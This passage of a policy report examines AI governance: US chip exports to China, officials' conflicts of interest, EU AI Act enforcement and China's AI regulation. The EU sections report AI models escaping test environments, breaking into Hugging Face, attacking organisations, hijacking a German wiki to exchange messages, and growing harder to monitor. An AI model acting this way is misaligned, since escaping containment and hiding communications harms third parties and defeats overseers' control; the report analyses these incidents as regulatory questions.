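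Huang told congressional investigators on 1 December 2026 how he and Trump had set the government's share of Nvidia's H200 sales to China. Trump asked for half of the proceeds, Huang offered 15 per cent, and they settled on 25 per cent, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026).

The president's advisers disagreed about the sales. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wanted to sell chips abroad so that other countries would depend on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of the H20 on similar grounds, because it was far from Nvidia's best product. But the Wall Street Journal reported that before Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in October 2025, Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, all advised him against allowing sales of the more advanced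 Blackwell generation.

In Congress, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar, opposed selling even the H20. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the bargain itself, saying, "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue." Once the government takes a share of sales, the officials who judge whether a sale is dangerous work for a government that earns money by approving it.

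Huang argues that a ban on chip sales to China would give the Chinese company Huawei a protected market to grow in, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Amodei thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Both men have a commercial interest, because Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. The disagreement depends partly on whether Chinese developers buy Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's or in addition to them. If they buy both, American sales increase the computing power available to China and may do little to hold Huawei back.

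Huang came under greater scrutiny in November 2026. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) described a scandal around him that had revived the debate over whether Washington does enough to keep advanced chips from China. The scrutiny extends to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. American officials were already investigating it in 2025, when Nvidia said it had found no evidence of chips being diverted.

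Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* that Trump defended Huang on 1 December, saying "We have to let him get back to business", and played down the restrictions on Blackwell. Two days later Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. For now, the H200 arrangement gives Nvidia a legal route into China, and the rules on its newer chips depend heavily on what the president decides next.

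*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026. In that same quarter, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline. Lobbying totals would not have predicted this, and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's direct access to Trump was probably more useful than either company's lobbyists.

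### Officials with a stake in the industry

Some people with industry interests have worked inside the government. Birhane and colleagues note that Elon Musk gave about $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. From January to May 2025, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal staff and contracts. During that time he also owned the AI developer xAI and ran SpaceX, a large government contractor. When people complained, the White House said Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict of interest, which left it largely to him to judge whether he had one.

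In July 2025, after Musk had left the government, the Pentagon gave xAI an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each received one with the same ceiling around the same time, so the size of xAI's award is not evidence of favouritism, though Musk's position may have helped xAI to join that group.

Sacks had influence over AI policy for longer. He took part in decisions on chip exports and state laws, and later helped shorten the testing period in the president's June order. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks dismissed the article. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules, sold the holdings government ethics officials told him to sell, and lost money by serving.

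Sacks also had formal permission, because the White House gave him waivers for cryptocurrency and AI. Federal law generally forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House can waive this rule if it finds the interest too small to affect the official's integrity. The waivers are a better defence against the accusation that he broke the law than against the concern about his judgement, because the White House that wanted his advice also decided whether his investments were small enough.

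A government that hired nobody from the industry would have trouble understanding what it was regulating. But the White House has applied its standards on industry ties unevenly. It removed Collin Burns from CAISI partly because he had worked at Anthropic, yet let Sacks advise the president while he held hundreds of technology investments. A consistent rule would let both serve once they sold their interests in the companies their work affected.

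### When a company asks for rules

Sacks has made the opposite accusation against Anthropic, writing in October 2025 that it was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported exempting smaller developers from California's SB 53.

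The idea behind the charge is plausible. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose it to capture, because they seek expertise from the dominant companies. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. SB 53 fits this description fairly well, since Anthropic had published a safety framework two years earlier. But the law's revenue threshold makes it a poor way to hold back start-ups.

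*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also raises concerns about a central regulator, but notes that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules rather than sought new ones. It adds that AI developers are not the only group that could capture a regulator, since lawyers, doctors and teachers whose work AI threatens might use one to keep AI out of their professions.

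Support for a rule is better evidence of sincerity when the rule would hurt the supporter more than its competitors. Anthropic's opposition to chip sales in China is weak evidence because restrictions hurt its Chinese rivals. Anthropic has also proposed a waiting period before developers use a much stronger model to build the next one. This is better evidence because the delay would probably hurt the leading developers most, including Anthropic.

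A company's private lobbying should also match its public statements. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. If the draft bill that Anthropic circulated this autumn is as weak as Hashim judged, it counts against the company on this point. Better evidence would be whether Anthropic supports outside inspectors who can block its releases, and whether it still supports them after they have blocked one.

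### Whom the public trusts

In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 62 per cent of US adults said they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 59 per cent said the same of American companies' ability to develop and use AI responsibly. The difference is too small to mean much, and the questions concerned different tasks. A person could doubt that officials can write good rules and still trust companies even less to manage without them.

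Pew also asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent chose not far enough, and 21 per cent chose too far. Many people evidently want the government to regulate AI more, even though they expect it to do so badly.

Poll respondents are less divided about companies regulating themselves. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 82 per cent of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

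Trust in government also depends on who is governing. Joe Biden was president during Pew's 2024 survey. In spring 2025, with Trump in office, Pew asked whether people trusted the United States to regulate the use of AI effectively. Forty-four per cent of Americans did and 47 per cent did not. Fifty-four per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted it, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

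## The European Union's AI Act and its enforcement

In a Pew survey of 25 countries that spring, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, against 37 per cent for the United States. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the legal power to examine a frontier model, order its developer to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer. CAISI and UK AISI cannot compel developers to do anything.

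### What the Act requires of developers

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes it as the first legal framework on AI anywhere. Most of it concerns particular uses, such as sorting job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) lists the basic duties of anyone who supplies such a model in Europe: keeping technical documentation, telling companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, having a policy for obeying copyright law, and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free licence may be exempt from some of these duties.

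Developers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning ones capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that a model qualifies, but may argue that the model is not dangerous, according to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Commission can also add other models based on their size, test results and reach. Developers must test all these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Unlike California's SB 53, which mostly requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, the European law requires them to reduce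 the risk, although it does not specify how much reduction is enough.

In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that fills in the details of the Act. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted it with about a thousand participants. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Companies that refuse to sign must show compliance some other way.

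The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, defines in advance how much risk it will accept, and sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators. If its model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to send a first report, while SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents.

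About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

Signatories still do most of the measuring themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check how much computing power a company used and what its tests found.

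### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

The AI Act's duties for model developers nearly disappeared before the Act was finished. The Commission proposes EU laws, but the elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states sit, must both agree on the text. The Commission's 2021 proposal predated ChatGPT and regulated uses of AI rather than models. In June 2023 Parliament voted to add binding duties for model developers.

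That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing Parliament's idea. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. Developers would publish a model card, a short document describing what a model can do and how they tested it.

Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies trying to catch up with OpenAI, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral. The companies argued that the law should regulate how people use a model, and that heavy regulation of the model itself would leave Europe dependent on American models. Their opponents pointed out that if the law regulated only uses, a small firm building a medical chatbot on another company's model would be legally responsible for a fault in that model that it could neither see nor fix.

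Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together represented about 47 per cent, so they needed only one more government, however small. In December 2023, after three days of talks, negotiators agreed on binding duties but applied the heavier ones only to models above the computing threshold. They left much of the detail to a code of practice, which gave the three governments part of what they wanted. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

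George Stigler expected established companies to seek rules that keep out newcomers. In this dispute, the newcomers lobbied against the rules, and governments supported them. Mistral's argument lost some of its appeal in February 2024, when it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. Several members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral had presented itself as Europe's independent alternative to companies like Microsoft.

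American developers had also lobbied the EU. In 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, which Time magazine published in June 2023. The final Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk merely because someone could use them for a high-risk purpose.

### The digital omnibus and pressure from Washington

Opponents tried again once the Act was law. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code, Bloomberg reported. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission published the code a week later anyway. In August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies.

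Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had said she opposed delaying the Act, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. But she wanted the technical standards ready and the national authorities in place, and the standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, which would postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses. The Financial Times had reported that pressure from large technology companies and the Trump administration was also behind the rethink. Both explanations could be true, since officials who already wanted a delay could use the late standards to justify it.

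Parliament and the Council adopted fixed new dates. The duties on listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, were postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those on AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys, to August 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026. The omnibus therefore helped companies that use AI in sensitive decisions much more than it helped frontier developers.

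A law with several veto players can sometimes be changed quickly. The Commission, Parliament and the Council rewrote the AI Act's timetable in less than nine months because all three preferred delaying the rules to enforcing them without standards.

### Who enforces the model rules

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced two advisory bodies, a Scientific Panel of 60 experts and an Advisory Forum. Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* explained that the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects a concrete risk from a model. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

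| Body | Who belongs to it | Part in controlling frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | One commissioner from each member state | Imposes fines and restrictions; proposes changes to the law |
| AI Office | Commission officials | Requests information, evaluates models, prepares cases |
| AI Board | Representatives of national governments | Advises, and must be consulted before the AI Office evaluates a model |
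| Scientific Panel | Independent experts | Issues alerts, helps with evaluation |
| National authorities | Officials of each member state | Police particular uses of AI, with the AI Office's help on models |
| Parliament and Council | Elected members; national ministers | Amend the law and set the budget |

Only the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model or take the model off the market. The developer therefore does not face 27 national regulators with different views, whereas in the United States it might face several states.

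The AI Office can demand documents and, if those are not enough, access to the model for testing. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

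A regulation in force since 10 August governs how the Commission uses these powers. It covers how a developer must provide access and how the Commission chooses outside experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. A company facing a fine can see the Commission's file and answer preliminary findings in writing. Anthropic had neither right when Howard Lutnick's letter arrived in June. But that letter took two models offline within hours, whereas a developer in the EU process could use these rights to gain time while it keeps a dangerous model running.

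The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is slightly more than CAISI, which has no law to enforce. The AI Office as a whole had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on other matters, such as promoting European AI. Another issue of the same newsletter, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), reported that critics within Europe thought the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and spending too little on enforcement.

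The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. A commissioner trying to avert tariffs on European cars has a reason to postpone a fine on an American company. Nobody has shown that this has happened under the AI Act, but an independent agency would have less reason to let trade negotiations affect its enforcement.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

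The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, described the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and the requests as a sign that the grace period was over (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

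After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations, both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), as summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One topic of the requests was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

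According to Uuk, the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question goes beyond the summer's accidents, because a developer that cannot monitor a model may not know that it has an incident to report.

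Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal case or a fine.

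OpenAI's record on incident reports is mixed. It notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach, according to Euractiv. But the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In the spring, OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. OpenAI reported this incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such reports "are not just a tick-box", but would not say when OpenAI had filed this one.

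### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The Act has two research exemptions that OpenAI and Anthropic might use as a defence. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer makes and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) probably frees OpenAI from any duty to report the breach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market, and that experts disagree on how it applies before then.

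According to Soares, the Commission holds that a developer's duties cover a model's whole lifecycle, from the start of the large pre-training run until the developer retires the model. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, and a company can make several versions from one run. If a company sold one version in Europe and another version, used only by its researchers, attacked a hospital, the Commission could argue that both belong to one model's lifecycle, so the risk assessment should have covered the research version too. This argument would be much weaker if the research version came from a separate pre-training run and never went on sale.

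The facts of the Hugging Face case support both sides. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* stresses that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. But according to Andrš (2026) in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI's technical report found that a research model used only inside the company had "the broadest confirmed role".

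The Act may cover even a model that a company never sells. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* explains that purely internal models are generally outside the Act, but only if they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's products might fail the first condition, and one that breaks into other people's computers arguably fails the second. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out four ways of reading the Act to include internal models and tests each against the exemptions. He finds the exemption for scientific research especially complicated.

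The exception for real-world testing may help the Commission, since the models attacked real organisations. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory to gather data, so OpenAI could reply that it ran a laboratory test and the model got out. On that reading, a developer that fails to contain its model keeps its exemption, while one that openly arranges a supervised trial outside the laboratory loses it. The legislators very probably didn't intend this result, but a court might still read the Act this way.

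The Commission may have a stronger case if it treats the escape as evidence of an earlier failure. Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then have to show that a competent assessment of a model covered by the Act would have found the danger. OpenAI could also object that the breach came before August 2026, when the Commission's power to impose fines began. The duties had applied since August 2025, so the objection is not obviously right, but a court would probably have to settle it.

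### How the EU got access to Mythos

The negotiations over Anthropic's Mythos show that the Act helps little with a model that is not on sale in Europe. At first Anthropic shared the model mainly with American partners, although UK AISI could test it too. Europeans had good reason to want access. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that a major software flaw can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while advanced AI can produce a way to exploit one in minutes or hours.

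OpenAI was first to offer the Commission access to a new model. Around the same time, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier's response that the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos once the AI Office's powers began in August.

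Commission officials arranged to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its programme for selected testers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* adds that they were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. This was a sensible concern, because a tool that searches a government's network for flaws may also reveal them to the company that runs the tool.

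Less than two weeks after the offer, the US government barred all foreigners from Mythos 5. CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, complained that the EU was "queuing" to see a threat to its own infrastructure, and that Washington could deny it access overnight. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to evaluate models' hacking abilities itself rather than rely on what developers attest.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos. ENISA has since begun testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had disclosed which configuration of Mythos ENISA received,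 so outsiders cannot tell whether the model's safeguards were switched off.

The approaching August deadline may have encouraged Anthropic to cooperate, but the company made its offer two months before the Commission could have compelled it to, and British testers got access without any such threat. Anthropic also wanted European governments and businesses as customers. The agreement gave access to ENISA, a cybersecurity agency that cannot fine a developer or restrict a model, so it would have to persuade the Commission to act on a bad result.

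### Whether developers behave differently

Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU insists its law is strong enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face huge fines or even bans. So far the threat has mainly produced paperwork, some of it useful. OpenAI had to explain itself to the AI Office, which had the power to reject its answers and rejected the first set in October. No American agency has published comparable questions about how the two companies contain their models.

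There is much less evidence that the Act has made models safer. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code before their models escaped. In February 2026, six months after the Act's duties began to apply, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. OpenAI halted its largest training run in August, but it had just suffered an embarrassing breach and cited its own safety concerns as the reason. The Act may have prevented worse conduct, but it is too early to credit it with that.

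Enforcement could change this. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators might keep models off the internet until a developer had fixed their safety problems. He doubted that restricting sales would be enough, because a developer can say it has shut down the offending model and is using another. A developer might also stop selling in Europe if it decided that a fine would cost more than its customers there were worth. Its models would keep running in American data centres and could still reach a German wiki.

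## China's ministries and AI control

China has a single ruling party, and neither its legislature nor its courts can overrule the party's leaders, whereas the EU's rules had to satisfy a parliament and 27 national governments. If any strong state could avoid the problem of officials who want different things, it would most likely be China.

### The agencies and their aims

| Body | Main aims | Powers over AI |
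|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Control of online content, data security | Registers AI services, orders changes, punishes companies |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial growth | Makes industrial policy, shapes technical standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning | Steers investment and the building of data centres |
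| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research and innovation | Funds research, helps decide which technologies may leave the country |
| Ministry of Commerce | Trade | Runs export controls |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Public order, counter-intelligence | Police networks, investigate cybercrime and spying |

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this system "fragmented by design" because the agencies' agendas overlap and each agency limits the others. Responsibility is also divided among senior leaders. Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the CAC, while Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, oversees planning and science. Even a single agency can have conflicting jobs. The CAC censors the internet, but in August 2026 it also published a plan to help Chinese AI companies compete abroad,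 according to Trivium China.

The political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described a similar pattern, which scholars now call fragmented authoritarianism, in *Policy Making in China* (1988). Below the top leaders, ministries and provinces share power and often cannot give each other orders, so a policy advances through bargaining among them unless a top leader steps in.

These ministries resemble veto players, except that a leader can remove their veto. But leaders have limited time to intervene. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy, found in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies had done most of the work of shaping China's AI rules, and that Xi and other top leaders had not been the key players.

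### How the 2023 rules became softer

The CAC published draft rules for chatbots and other generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. The final measures followed in July.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | The CAC | The CAC and six other agencies |
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt, unless the company serves the public in China |
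| Training data | Developer must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Developer must take effective steps to improve its quality |
| The model's answers | Must be true and accurate | Developer must take effective steps to make them more accurate |
| Retraining after a forbidden answer | Within three months | Promptly, with no fixed deadline |
| Political content | Must follow "core socialist values" | Must follow "core socialist values" |

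No developer could have met the draft's standard for training data, because a large model learns from billions of web pages that nobody has checked. The six agencies that joined the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) were the planning commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. Promoting growth or innovation was among the main tasks of at least three of them.

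Sheehan attributes the change to an unusually open debate, in which scholars and companies criticised the draft while leaders worried about a weak economy and about falling behind the United States. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the law professor Angela Zhang, puts more weight on the state's own aims. Zhang argues that Chinese AI law gives the public little protection and mainly signals to investors, officials and companies that the government supports the industry. She also warns that this leniency could lead to accidents.

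The two explanations are compatible, and the list of signatories fits both. Because the ministries bargained in private, the list does not prove that any particular ministry demanded any particular change. But the CAC gave up a good deal on accuracy and almost nothing on political content, which suggests that it cared most about the latter.

Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final rules on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, softened several requirements but strengthened the protection of children. In April 2026, the industry ministry needed nine other agencies to join it in issuing rules on AI ethics reviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The central bank and the agriculture ministry had helped draft them.

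### What a model must pass before the public can use it

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to register it first. The company tests the model against a national standard and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials there test the model themselves and pass the file to the CAC in Beijing, which can approve it, ask for changes or refuse.

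The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical advice. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. The 5 per cent limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses to discuss China at all.

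These pass marks make sense for political content, because one forbidden answer about a party leader does little harm and the censors can delete it, but they would be far too low for weapons. If a model refused requests for help with a pathogen 95 per cent of the time, and each attempt was independent, someone who asked 14 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer. The list of 31 risks has no separate item for biological weapons, hacking or loss of control.

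Registration also comes too late to prevent some dangers. A company can train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it, because the 2023 measures exempt services that are not open to the public. The EU has a similar problem with models that escape during testing.

Recent enforcement has mostly concerned content too. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links this year's tougher enforcement to rules on labelling AI-generated material and to new sector-specific rules. The CAC punished the video app Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026).

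### Catastrophic risk in the official documents

Chinese officials write about catastrophic risk mostly in non-binding documents. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee and a computer emergency centre wrote under the CAC's guidance. The first version appeared in September 2024. The second, a year later, covered the use of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the risk of people losing control of AI. It also recommended more than 30 precautions, such as keeping the ability to restore an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A third version, from September 2026, extends to open-source models and to agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

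Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, write that the framework could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. That seems to be happening slowly. In November 2026 officials were preparing safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, partly to stop it from escaping human control. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable for them. A revised Cybersecurity Law now mentions AI but creates no detailed duties for companies, and the legislature has published no official draft of a general AI law, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

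Officials and their advisers also disagree about how urgent the danger is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Asia Society finds that no Chinese agency has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Chinese institutions present the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes, but it is a network that does no testing itself, although several of its members test models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has regulatory authority, but its director is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. He is more likely to lose his job over a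 chatbot that mocks the party than over one with dangerous knowledge of virology.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that binding rules at least as strong as California's SB 53 would make China's appeals for international cooperation more credible. SB 53 is a weak law, and China has not yet matched it on catastrophic risk. Chinese developers have not made up for this voluntarily, judging by their poor grades in the Future of Life Institute's index.

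### The export-control draft of October 2026

Many of China's best models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them without the developer's help. Developers cannot recall such a model, and nobody can track every copy. This is an odd policy for a government that values control, but Cheung and Wang (2026) describe several reasons for it in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. China has much less computing power than the United States, so it benefits when developers elsewhere improve its models. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their chips to a published model. Government offices, banks and the army can run open-weight models offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off their access.

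Some Chinese scholars want limits on open AI models. In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules: companies would register ordinary open models, submit frontier ones to security assessments and export controls, and normally keep the most sensitive ones closed. The commerce ministry meanwhile discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and officials at those meetings suggested treating leaks of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

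On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, gives details from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category, and restrict exports of models trained on "important data". It would also ban exports of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and restrict other agents above a set level of performance. The list also includes AI chip design.

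For large models, the draft sets three thresholds: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters (another name for weights), or abilities in the world's top ten. The last is awkward for developers because they cannot know a model's rank until they have seen their rivals' models. A model in eighth place could also become unrestricted just because three foreign companies released better ones.

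The draft has wide exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it exempts use through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A bank in Brazil could therefore use a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but the developer might need a licence to install it in the bank's own data centre. Technology already public through open releases or academic papers is also exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licensing.

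The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. But because the draft exempts remote use, a foreign criminal could still misuse a model through a website, though the model would be harder to copy and the developer could cut off access. The draft therefore does more to keep valuable technology under Chinese control than to protect foreigners from it. In June, American officials took the opposite view of remote use and treated a conversation with Claude as an export.

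The draft's effect on new open models is less clear. The exemption protects a model that is already public, but a company about to publish one may still need permission. Companies had to start registering some transfers immediately, and within a week Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". This suggests that the government wants to approve releases rather than end them. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) likewise concluded that Chinese leaders were not stopping the release of open models but were making clear that they could.

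Three months earlier, Reuters had reported talks about restricting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. The published draft did not restrict online access, presumably the outcome the companies wanted. Nobody outside the meetings knows whether the companies persuaded the ministry or it never intended to go further.

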